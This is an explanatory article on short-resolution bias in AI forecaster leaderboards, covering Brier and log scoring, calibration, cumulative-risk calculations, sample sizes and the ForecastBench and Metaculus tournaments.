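# Short-resolution bias in the evaluation of AI forecasters

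## How AI forecasters work and how forecasts are scored

An AI forecaster is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that gives probabilities for future events, usually with the help of a search engine and other tools. Several organisations rank these systems on public leaderboards by comparing their probabilities with what later happened. They can score a forecast only after the question's resolution, the moment its answer becomes known, so the leaderboards consist mostly of questions that resolved within days or months. Short-resolution bias is the distortion caused by judging forecasters only on questions that resolve soon.

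Suppose a forecaster is asked whether the United States and China will sign a treaty to slow down AI development, once with a deadline sixty days away and once with a deadline ten years away. The two versions differ in their horizon, the time between the forecast and the resolution. The sixty-day version will resolve within two months, so a leaderboard can include it. The ten-year version can resolve early only as Yes, if the governments sign a treaty before the deadline. A No takes the full ten years, and by then the system that made the forecast will probably be long out of use.

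Scoring only the ten-year questions that have already resolved biases the evaluation, because questions about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early only as Yes. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. A forecaster could exploit the bias by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast as the deadline approached. Metaculus prevents this by averaging scores over a question's whole planned life and assigning a score of zero to any time left after an early resolution.

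In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander put a treaty question of this kind to two commercial AI forecasters (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten). His version of the treaty included cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen gave it 2.2%. Alexander, whose political allies are working for such a treaty, remained hopeful. He supposed that the question fell outside what these systems are good at, and admitted that this looked bad coming from someone who had just been praising them. He may well be right about the systems, but a track record on sixty-day questions can't show whether he is.

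### The parts of an AI forecaster

The simplest working example is the set of in-house bots that Metaculus runs to compare models. Each combines a model with a news-search service and a fixed prompt. The prompt, which Metaculus has published, requires the model to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes, and finally a percentage. It also includes the reminder that "the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice is sound for forecasting a treaty within sixty days, but much less obviously sound for forecasting one within ten years.

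Stronger systems use more elaborate versions of the same parts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), from the London forecasting company Mantic, describes a standard design with an off-the-shelf model, a search stage, and a step that combines several forecasts into one.

The model supplies general knowledge and reasoning, but its training text stops at a knowledge cutoff. The stated cutoff for OpenAI's o3 was 31 May 2024. The model has to search for anything that has happened since. In older systems, the programmer fixed the search procedure: the model wrote a few queries, and the program pasted the results into the prompt. In newer systems, the model reads the results of each query before choosing the next. When Alexander asked FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, the system sent out three subordinate agents and read 16 websites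 within two minutes. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it returned a probability of 7%, with 212 sources.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater and reports that a single run may miss a key article, rely on the wrong historical frequency, or produce an outlier. Developers therefore run the model several times and average the forecasts. Suppose one run gives 60%, another gives 90%, and the event happens. Counting the event as 1, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The averaged forecast of 75% has a squared error of 0.0625. The reduction of 0.0225 equals the variance of the two forecasts around their mean. For any number of forecasts, the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error minus this variance, so averaging doesn't help when all the runs agree.

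A plain mean of the forecasts from several runs is hard to beat. When Alur and colleagues had a model read all the forecasts and give a final one, accuracy fell because the model gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor with a narrower task improved accuracy. It looks for points on which the runs disagree, searches for more information to settle them, and then gives a number.

The last part is recalibration. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, and Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings is the cause. Where 85% would be right, a model may give 60%. The usual remedy, Platt scaling, works on the odds:

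new odds = c × (old odds)^a

With c at 1 and a at 2, a forecast of 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) becomes 69%, and 85% becomes 97%, while 50% stays the same. A developer would naturally estimate a and c from questions that have already resolved, so the correction reflects how underconfident a model's forecasts are on questions that resolve quickly. Whether the same correction suits a ten-year forecast is an open question. It matters because a power of 2 would turn a 2.2% chance of a treaty into 0.05%.

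Some systems get more help than this. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a continually renewed test with two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated from templates using data series such as share prices or counts of protests. Market questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from forecasting platforms. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) presents the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which has the standard parts: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a web search of up to ten steps, an average of five runs, and Platt scaling fitted separately for each source of questions. On ForecastBench it also receives the current market price for each market question and the historical frequency for each dataset question. For questions from one source, the statistics collection DBnomics, it uses a conventional statistical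 tool instead of the language model. Such a system's score measures the performance of all these parts together, and separate experiments would be needed to determine how much the model's judgement contributed.

In other designs, the model does not pick the final probability. In *LEAP* (2026), another system first collects the evidence, the model judges how each item bears on the question, and an explicit Bayes' rule calculation turns those judgements into a probability.

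### The Brier score

The standard measure of a probability forecast is older than computers in most offices. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was writing for the United States Weather Bureau, where forecasters had an incentive to predict whatever the verification formula favoured and not what they expected. He called this "playing the system". His score takes the gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and squares it:

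Brier score = (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Brier added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2, but AI benchmarks generally use the 0-to-1 version used here. The Weather Bureau first tried the score on forecasts of rain over six-hour periods.

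To see why honesty pays, suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a treaty is q but reports p. The score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her report affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. If her real belief is 80%, she expects a score of 0.16 if she says 80%, 0.17 if she says 90%, and 0.20 if she claims certainty. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting her real belief. Many natural-looking rules are not strictly proper. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that awards the probability placed on the correct outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who says 5% averages 0.80 points under that rule, while one who gives the true chance of about 17% averages 0.72.

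The second term, q(1 − q), stays the same whatever probability the forecaster reports. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, so an average Brier score depends heavily on which questions are included. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% chance each. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and no insight into the coin tosses averages 0.125. Another forecaster, who has no insight into the rare events but lowers the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. The first forecaster would still be more useful to anyone who cares mainly about rare events, such as treaties between rival powers.

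### Base rate, calibration and discrimination

The base rate is how often events of a given kind happen. Brier noted that a forecaster with no skill at telling one day from another does best by giving the base rate every time. If it rains on three days in ten, this forecaster should say 30% each morning.

Such a forecaster would have excellent calibration, which means that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 30% of the events it gives a 30% chance happen. Paleka and colleagues show that a perfectly calibrated forecast can still be useless. In their example, 100 questions ask whether each of the 100 cardinals in a conclave will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one of the 100 is elected, but the forecast provides no information beyond the number of cardinals.

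A second forecaster, who follows Church news, gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95 candidates. Her calibration is worse, because a fifth of her 10% forecasts came true instead of a tenth. But unlike the first forecaster, she has discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

The Brier score combines both qualities. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out the standard way of splitting it:

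Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the base rate, which here is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The results for the conclave are below.

| Forecast | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for each cardinal | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| 10% for five, 0.5% for the rest | 0.0099 | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0085 |

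The better-informed forecaster scores better, as she should, but only by 0.0014. That difference would disappear on a leaderboard that averages these questions with hundreds of coin tosses. If both forecasters were known for good calibration, only her reputation would suffer.

### Scores against other forecasters

Raw scores depend heavily on the questions, so a common alternative is to compare forecasters on the same questions. Metaculus does this with the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, the log score is proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes more severely. A forecaster's peer score on a question is the average difference between their log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100.

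If three people give 90%, 70% and 50% to an event that then happens, their log scores are −0.105, −0.357 and −0.693, and their peer scores are +42, +4 and −46. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. A "spot" peer score counts only the forecasts in place at one set time, which is convenient for bots that answer once and never update.

A head-to-head score applies the same idea to two parties. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus compared a team of leading bots with a team of ten Pro forecasters, people with strong track records whom it pays to serve as a human benchmark. The bots scored −1.25 over 99 questions, too small a difference to distinguish from zero with that many questions. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a 79% chance would score about 1.25 points lower than one who gave it 80%.

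Relative scores account for question difficulty by comparing forecasters on the same questions. They don't correct for which questions were chosen, so beating the Pros on ten-week questions doesn't show that a system would beat them on longer ones. A positive score also doesn't show that a forecaster did well in absolute terms, because it depends on who else took part.

### Coverage, skill and transfer

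People who complain of short-resolution bias tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The coverage claim is that leaderboards mostly score questions that resolve quickly. ForecastBench's designers tried to avoid this by asking for forecasts on each dataset question at eight horizons, from seven days to ten years, and scoring each forecast when its date arrives. But the first round was in July 2024, so its three-year forecasts cannot be scored until mid-2027, and one year is still the longest horizon at which any dataset forecast has been resolved. Market questions that are still open get a provisional score for closeness to the previous day's crowd forecast, which measures agreement with other people's opinions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) argues that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons. Good Judgment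 sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the matter, but the dates support its claim. Its *Not So Fast* makes the same complaint about the Metaculus bot tournaments, and the spring 2026 questions did all resolve between January and May.

Counting scored forecasts by the time that passed before resolution, not by the questions' stated deadlines, is almost enough to settle the coverage claim. Alur and colleagues list ForecastBench questions with resolution dates as late as 2050, but the events they scored all resolved between July 2024 and June 2025. The speed of the leaderboards also suggests that scores come from forecasts that resolve quickly. A new system appears on ForecastBench's preliminary board after about ten days and on the main one after fifty, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July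 2026), where "superforecasters" are people with top records in forecasting tournaments.

The skill claim is that short-resolution questions require different abilities from long-resolution ones. A sixty-day treaty forecast may need only a search for scheduled summits, a look at the betting odds and a strong presumption that nothing will change. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suspected that forecasters learn habits from short questions that hurt them on long ones, such as the belief that things change more slowly than one expects. He also pointed out that a bad habit can go unpenalised for a long time. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who says 0% will outscore one who says 2% every year until it happens, which takes fifty years on average.

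But the same abilities are clearly of some use at long range too. FutureSearch gave a 7% chance that colds would be halved, based partly on fifty years of failed vaccine research (a base rate) and recent trial results (news). A human superforecaster whom Alexander consulted gave 5 to 10%. So showing that AI forecasters rely on news, prices and base rates isn't enough. Supporting the skill claim would require experiments that remove one of these aids at a time, on the same questions, and measure whether the loss of accuracy changes as the horizon grows.

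The transfer claim is that the rankings would change at long horizons. It could be false even if the other two are true, since the systems that are best at finding news might also be best at thinking about the next decade. Paleka and colleagues mention that models trained on ImageNet, an image collection with an odd surplus of dog breeds, still learned features that were useful elsewhere. They add that there is little evidence of such carry-over for forecasting benchmarks.

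Direct evidence would come from scoring the same group of forecasters on both quick-resolving and slow-resolving questions and comparing the two rankings. For AI systems, that means either waiting years or testing on past events, which risks leakage, where information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the system. The comparison also needs the score of a plain base-rate forecast on the same slow-resolving questions, because ten systems could rank in the same order at sixty days and at ten years, yet all score worse than the base rate at ten years.

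## What scores on quick questions can say about long-range skill

Nobody has yet scored an AI forecaster on a question that took ten years to resolve. But we can answer part of the question in advance by calculating how soon two forecasters with different views of the long run would receive different scores.

The link between short and long horizons is the cumulative-risk formula. If an event has a chance f of happening in each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

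1 − (1 − f)^T

The part in brackets is the chance of getting through one year without the event, and raising it to the power T gives the chance of getting through all T years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use nuclear war as their example in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. A 1% chance each year comes to 63.4% over a century. Adding the yearly chances would give 100%, and people do make mistakes of this sort. T can also be a fraction, so a one-month question has T = 1/12.

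### A steady risk

Suppose the true chance that two rival powers sign a treaty is 2% a year, and a forecaster believes it is 10%. On a one-month question she says 0.87% when she should say 0.17%. This error worsens her expected Brier score by the squared gap between the two probabilities, which is about 0.00005. On a ten-year question she says 65% when she should say 18%, and the same mistaken belief worsens her expected score by 0.22, about 4,400 times as much.

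One remedy is to ask many quick questions. For example, an evaluator could ask every month for a year whether each of fifty pairs of rival governments will sign a treaty that month, which makes 600 questions. If the questions are independent, the evaluator should expect about one treaty if the yearly rate per pair is 2% and about five if it is 10%. An evaluator who inferred the higher rate from three or more treaties, and the lower rate from fewer, would be wrong about one time in ten, whichever rate was true.

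Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give a general way to work out how many questions a comparison needs. Call the two forecasts b and p, and the outcome o. The gap between the two Brier scores is

(b − o)² − (p − o)² = b² − p² − 2o(b − p)

Only the last term depends on luck, so the variance of the gap is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)², where q is the true probability. If p is correct, the expected gap is (b − q)². For an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent questions has to be at least

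n = 6.2 × 4q(1 − q) / (b − q)²

The formula gives these results for the treaty. They are rough for the one-month questions because the method works poorly with so few events.

| Horizon | Chance at 2% a year | Chance at 10% a year | Expected cost of the error | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.17% | 0.87% | 0.00005 | about 830 |
| One year | 2% | 10% | 0.0064 | about 76 |
| Ten years | 18% | 65% | 0.22 | about 17 |

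Quick questions are at less of a disadvantage than the 4,400-fold difference suggests. The 830 one-month questions add up to about 69 years of observation, and the 17 ten-year questions add up to 170. The quick questions can also run at the same time and finish within a month. If events occurred at steady rates, a leaderboard with enough quick questions would be a good test of long-range forecasters.

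### A risk that grows

Now suppose that the chance of a treaty starts at 2% a year and doubles every year, to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. One forecaster sees the growth coming, and another assumes that the rate will stay at 2%. Throughout the first year they give the same answer to every question about that year, so no number of first-year questions can separate them. Their forecasts for the next five years are nevertheless far apart:

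Constant rate: 1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%

Doubling rate: 1 − (0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84 × 0.68) = 50.6%

The expected cost of the constant-rate forecast is 0.17, on a question where the leaderboard had given no reason to prefer either forecaster.

The calculation treats the risk as constant within each year. If the risk rose smoothly, the two forecasters would begin to differ slightly during the first year, but that would hardly help. Even in the second year, when the true rate is 4%, telling them apart would take about 28,500 independent one-month questions by the same formula. In the third year, it would take about 6,200.

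Epidemic forecasting has the same problem, known in statistics as *underspecification*. Several models fit the data equally well but give different predictions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) demonstrates this with a simulated outbreak, in which parameter values that fit the early weeks equally well gave very different forecasts of the later course. This happens because early case numbers show the difference between the infection and recovery rates, but not the size of either rate. Suppose each carrier of a slow disease infects 0.2 people a day and 10% of carriers recover each day, while each carrier of a fast disease infects 0.6 people a day and 50% recover each day. Both outbreaks start by growing at 10% a day, but in the standard model the slow disease eventually infects about 80% of the population and the fast one about 31%.

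So a large set of quick questions can test a forecaster's view of a stable rate, but it can test her view of how the rate will change only if other cases are at a later stage of the same process. For example, if other pairs of governments were already several years into the process, quick questions about them would show whether the chance of a treaty really does double. Quick questions can't test her view of a change that has no precedent.

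### Rare events in an average

Leaderboards also mix rare events with other questions, and an average Brier score gives the rare events very little weight. In Paleka and colleagues' mixed set of 50 coin tosses and 50 rare events, a forecaster who gives the base rate on every question averages 0.149. Answering the rare-event questions perfectly would lower that average by only 0.024, to 0.125. Improving the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 would lower it by 0.05, to about 0.10.

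That takes a lot of insight into coin tosses. The forecaster has to sort them correctly into a group with an 82% chance and a group with an 18% chance. But the rarer the event, the less insight the rival needs. The most anyone can gain on the one-month treaty question, even by knowing the answer, is 0.0017. A forecaster could gain as much on a coin toss by telling 54% chances from 46% chances. Calling a fair coin 51% loses 0.0001, which is twice the loss from mistaking a 2% yearly risk for a 10% one on a one-month question.

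The log score puts more weight on rare events. With it, the treaty error worsens the score by about 0.0043 on a one-month question and the 51% forecast for a coin toss worsens it by 0.0002, so the order is reversed. But using the log score doesn't add treaties to the data, and the score is very sensitive to mistakes in recording outcomes. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% when an AI search tool resolved machine-written questions. At 1%, the 600 treaty questions would contain about six treaties recorded by mistake and one real one, and the forecaster who said 10% a year would look better than the other.

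Wrongly recorded outcomes also change what a forecaster should report. Paleka and colleagues work out a case in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fixed share of outcomes is recorded wrongly. If that share is 1%, a forecaster gets the best expected log score by keeping every forecast between about 2% and 98%. Both treaty forecasters would then report 2% every month, and the data would no longer show that they disagree.

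### Shared shocks

All these sample sizes assume independent questions. Questions on a leaderboard resolve in the same few months of the same world, and one war or election can move dozens of them together. If any two questions have a correlation of ρ in the score gap between two forecasters, then n questions carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 200 questions and a correlation of 0.1, that is 200 / 20.9, or about 10. Adding questions barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also 10. The 600 treaty questions would fare no better.

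Nechepurenko and Shuvalov acknowledge that their formula breaks down when several markets concern the same election, and they recommend statistical corrections that treat related questions as a group. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), which deals with language-model tests in general, points out that these corrections understate the uncertainty when there are few groups. With only one group of a given kind, no method can estimate from the sample how much such groups differ. A tournament held in a single spring is close to this case, because its many questions all come from the same spring.

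Good forecasters are hard to tell apart, even without allowing for shared shocks. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a Brier gap of 0.02 takes about 350 questions, and a gap of 0.01 about 1,400, when the questions have even odds and the two forecasters typically differ by 15 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the confidence intervals of many leading entries on ForecastBench overlap substantially. It also tested whether Cassi AI's entry was more accurate than the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41, so a lead of that size would be unsurprising if the two were equally accurate.

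### Winning by betting on one event

Shared shocks also give forecasters a chance to win by gambling. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether every later coin in a contest lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Forecasters can't see the result, so the honest forecast for each later toss is 50%. Paleka and colleagues compare this forecast with two reckless ones, "always 67%" and "always 33%". Whichever way the hidden coin lands, one reckless forecaster has an expected log score of −0.64 per toss, the honest one −0.69, and the other reckless one −0.87. With enough tosses, the honest forecaster almost never wins. Averaged over both possibilities, however, each reckless forecaster scores about −0.75, which is worse than the honest one.

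In a real contest, the hidden coin might be a presidential election. A system that treated its favourite as certain to win, and adjusted all its forecasts for the following year to match, would have a better chance of coming first than a system that allowed for both results. Paleka and colleagues doubt that today's language models do this on purpose, since the models aren't consistent enough. But it can also happen by accident. If fifty systems enter with different biases, the one whose bias happens to suit that year will probably come top, and its score will overstate its skill. Testing the same systems from several starting dates would help, provided the results don't all depend on the same election.

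The human winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted that he had chosen his answers to maximise his chance of winning, at the expense of accuracy on individual questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) measured the incentive to do this by simulating a five-question contest in which a forecaster who knew the true probabilities faced 30 rivals. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting the answers to two of the questions.

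In their simulation, forecasters had much less to gain from distorting any one forecast when there were about ten or more questions. This result is reassuring only if the questions are independent. In the hidden-coin contest, where they are not, every extra toss makes it more certain that a reckless forecaster will win.

Sempere and Lawsen also found a scoring rule that rewarded exaggeration about events that might happen soon. In 2021 the platform Good Judgment Open weighted a forecaster's Brier score by the share of the question's life during which she had a forecast in place. If a one-year question resolved after two weeks, those two weeks counted as its whole life. Take an event with a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark and no chance afterwards. A forecaster who says p for two weeks and 0% from then on has an expected score of

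0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is lowest, and therefore best, when p is 74%. The mistake hardly matters if the event doesn't happen, because fifty weeks of correct zeros dilute it.

A forecaster in the top 1% of a similar platform, CSET-Foretell, expressed this attitude in a comment on whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against a large technology company by 2025. He said he would earn a lot of points if the question resolved Yes, but a No would probably take years, and by then he wouldn't care about his score.

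### Habits that suit short questions

Forecasters can learn the wrong lesson from quick questions even when nobody is gaming them. Sempere suspects that forecasters learn from short questions to expect too little change over long periods, and compares this habit to the saying that people overestimate what they can do in a week and underestimate what they can do in ten years.

In his example, a forecaster treats a 2% yearly risk as zero. By the cumulative-risk formula, she will be wrong on only about one in 600 one-month questions, and rounding to zero worsens her average Brier score by less than three millionths of a point. Over 35 years, however, the event has a 51% chance of happening, so a forecast of zero is no more reliable than a coin toss.

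Whether the habit does harm depends on what the forecaster has learned. If she has learned that this sort of event happens about once in fifty years, she can safely apply the formula to any horizon, as long as the rate holds. If she has only learned to say No, she can't safely extend that habit to longer horizons, even though her monthly scores would be almost identical. Sempere thinks the danger is greatest when forecasters pick up an intuition that works and can't tell where it came from. He adds that they may have adapted to a period of comparative technological stagnation, much as start-ups adapted to low interest rates.

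He uses a disagreement about AI to illustrate how little a good short-term record settles. Samotsvety, the forecasting group he belongs to, expected more transformative change from AI than the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute had chosen for its study of existential risk. Both groups included people with excellent records on short questions, so a reader can't tell from those records which group to believe.

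The worry applies, if anything, more directly to AI forecasters, because Metaculus tells its bots in their prompt that the world usually changes slowly. Training can also favor short-range skill. If developers train a model on past questions in shuffled order, it may learn who won an election before it has to predict the primaries. Paleka and colleagues note that ordering the questions by date prevents this, but teaches the model to predict only over short horizons.

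### General skills and irreducible error

Short-resolution bias may matter less than it seems. Calibration, careful reasoning and a willingness to update on new evidence look like general skills, and a forecaster who has them on sixty-day questions will presumably have them on ten-year questions too. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) offers some support. A language model rated tournament forecasters' written reasoning, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy on individual forecasts. That correlation is weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation, but luck affects any single forecast so much that a much stronger correlation would be surprising.

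Forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues collected from experts and non-experts in 1988 and 1997 provide more direct support. Accuracy fell faster as the time horizon grew on topics where experts had no advantage at shorter range, so the shorter-range forecasts carried some information about the longer-range ones. But the shorter range was five years, far longer than any AI leaderboard has scored.

General skills can also be good enough for short questions but too coarse for long ones. Suppose a forecaster never goes below 1%. On a one-month question about the 2% treaty, this worsens her expected score by only 0.00007, and nobody would call her badly calibrated. But a steady 1% a month comes to 70% over ten years. Willingness to update has a similar limit. In the doubling-risk example, there is an 87% chance that no treaty exists after three years, so a forecaster who assumed a constant rate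 and watched only for treaties would probably have seen no reason to change her mind.

The other objection is that long-range events may be too noisy for any test to separate forecasters. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves and which no amount of intelligence can remove. They think trained humans are already close to that limit in forecasting, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform them, especially when they work in teams, on geopolitical events such as elections. Their claim isn't specifically about long horizons, but chance has more time to accumulate over ten years than over ten weeks.

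Daniel Reeves disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI in general but agrees with them about forecasting. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (July 2026), he cites a study he co-wrote on American football, baseball and film revenues, in which prediction markets only narrowly beat polls and very simple statistical models. He thinks most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather.

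In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make themselves unpredictable, using salary caps and draft systems to keep the teams even. In the sports data, prediction markets beat a flat 50% guess by about 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus, where most questions concern geopolitics, the Pro forecasters beat it by 0.13. The difference shows that sport is a poor guide to how predictable politics is, but not how much better than the Pros a forecaster could do. Alexander's estimates of that rest on what he calls napkin maths.

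Irreducible error also limits a test less than it first appears to, because forecasters can still do much worse than the best possible score. On the ten-year treaty question, a forecaster who knows that the rate is 2% has an expected Brier score of 0.15, which nobody can improve on without knowing more. A forecaster who believes the rate is 10% has an expected score of 0.37. The event is equally random for both, but 17 independent questions of this kind would probably be enough to tell them apart. Noise makes a test hopeless only when forecasters give nearly the same probabilities, and then it hardly matters whose forecast is used.

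A longer horizon doesn't always mean more noise. Tetlock and colleagues compare slow political change to a house on a steep hill. An engineer can't say when the house will slide, but can say how quickly the risk grows. Alexander suspects that someone who truly understood both AI and economics could know almost everything there is to know about whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. If he is right, some of the questions with the most room for skill can't be scored on any leaderboard for decades.

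## Live tournaments of AI and human forecasters

Three public contests compare AI forecasters with strong human forecasters on events that have not happened yet, so leakage is of little concern. They are ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, and two Metaculus competitions, the FutureEval bot tournament and the Metaculus Cup. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems were roughly level with the best humans in all three, on questions that mostly resolved within days or months.

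### The questions on ForecastBench

ForecastBench's organisers release a new set of questions every second Sunday. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), which recalculates the benchmark's scores from its public data, reports that a set now has 500 questions, half market questions and half dataset questions. A typical dataset question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, at horizons of 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and one, three, five and ten years. A full round can therefore produce 2,000 dataset forecasts, 750 of which look at least three years ahead. No forecasts at those longer horizons have come due yet.

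The questions come from nine sources, and the organisers aim to draw equal numbers from each. Five of the sources are datasets, so conflict and protest counts, which come from the ACLED database, should make up about a fifth of the dataset questions. ACLED's share of the full question bank is larger. In an early count by Karger and colleagues, it supplied 3,220 of the 6,435 questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways, since they often require judgement about novel, one-off events. Good Judgment disputes this, pointing out that the Institute's own examples include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records provide much of the information needed to answer both.

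Many market questions are also nearly settled when forecasters see them. Dominus found that half were priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A question priced at 3% can still require a lot of judgement, as the treaty question does. But rare events have little effect on an average Brier score, so forecasters gain little on the board by getting such questions right.

### The horizon mix

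The time since a system entered determines which forecast horizons can be scored. A system joins the preliminary board once about 225 of its dataset forecasts have resolved. A round contains 250 dataset questions, so ten days after entering, a system can reach that number only with its seven-day forecasts, and its first ranking is based entirely on them. When it reaches the main board on day 50, half of the resolved dataset forecasts from its first round are seven-day forecasts and half are one-month forecasts.

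Entering more rounds doesn't shift a system's scored forecasts toward longer horizons, because the later rounds have had less time to resolve. Suppose a system enters a round every two weeks for a year. By the end, 26 of its rounds have reached the seven-day mark, 24 the 30-day mark, 20 the 90-day mark, 14 the 180-day mark, and one the one-year mark. About 1% of its scored dataset forecasts therefore have a one-year horizon.

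The human forecasts have had longer to resolve. The superforecasters made their forecasts on 21 July 2024, and the first published results used 422 of their dataset forecasts, at the four horizons up to 180 days. By August 2026, Dominus counted 521. The additional 99 are presumably the one-year forecasts, which came due in July 2025.

| Scored dataset forecasts | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 1 year | 3 years or more |
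|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system, one round, day 50 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI system, a round every fortnight for a year | 31% | 28% | 24% | 16% | 1% | 0 |
| Superforecasters, by August 2026 | about 20% | about 20% | about 20% | about 20% | about 20% | 0 |

Market questions have no fixed horizons, but those that resolve quickly also dominate the scores. The superforecasters answered 90 market questions, and only 57 had resolved two years later. The score therefore leaves out the 33 slowest market questions, the ones that would best test long-range judgement.

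So the coverage claim holds, and more strongly for AI systems than for the humans they compete with.

### The 2024 human baseline

Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for a nine-day exercise. Each forecaster began with 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and answer further questions. Each question received eight forecasts on average, and the median counted as the human forecast.

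A 2024 comparison tested superforecasters, members of the public and AI systems on the same questions. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.096. The median of a survey of 500 members of the public scored 0.121, and the best AI system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

The comparison between models and superforecasters has since become indirect. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that by early 2026 the newest models on the leaderboard had answered none of the same questions as the original superforecasters. Comparing them therefore requires an adjustment for question difficulty.

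### Comparing scores on different questions

For market questions, ForecastBench treats the market price's squared error as the question's difficulty and subtracts it from the forecaster's squared error. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market price. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market price had 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173.

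Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers estimate their difficulty from how other forecasters did. Suppose that on the 2024 questions the superforecasters averaged 0.12 and an older model averaged 0.15. Two years later, on a new set, the older model averages 0.17 and a new system averages 0.14. The new system beats the older model by 0.03, just as the superforecasters did, so the new system and the superforecasters get equal adjusted scores. In practice, a series of models is needed to link the two sets, because the difficulty estimates exclude any model more than a year past its training cutoff.

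This method assumes that, apart from luck, the gap between two forecasters is the same on every question. The dispute about short-resolution bias is partly about whether that is true. Suppose the superforecasters' lead of 0.03 over the older model was an average of 0.01 at short horizons and 0.05 at long ones. The new system led the older model by 0.03 on forecasts that looked only a week or a month ahead, so the method would still rate it level with the superforecasters. It would actually be ahead of them at short horizons, and nobody would know who was ahead at long ones.

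Dominus checked a related assumption for market questions. Forecasters generally do better against the market when the market is uncertain, so a forecaster who got more of those questions would look better than she was. Correcting for this moved the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. This suggests that differences in market uncertainty had little effect on the score, but it leaves open whether the time questions take to resolve matters.

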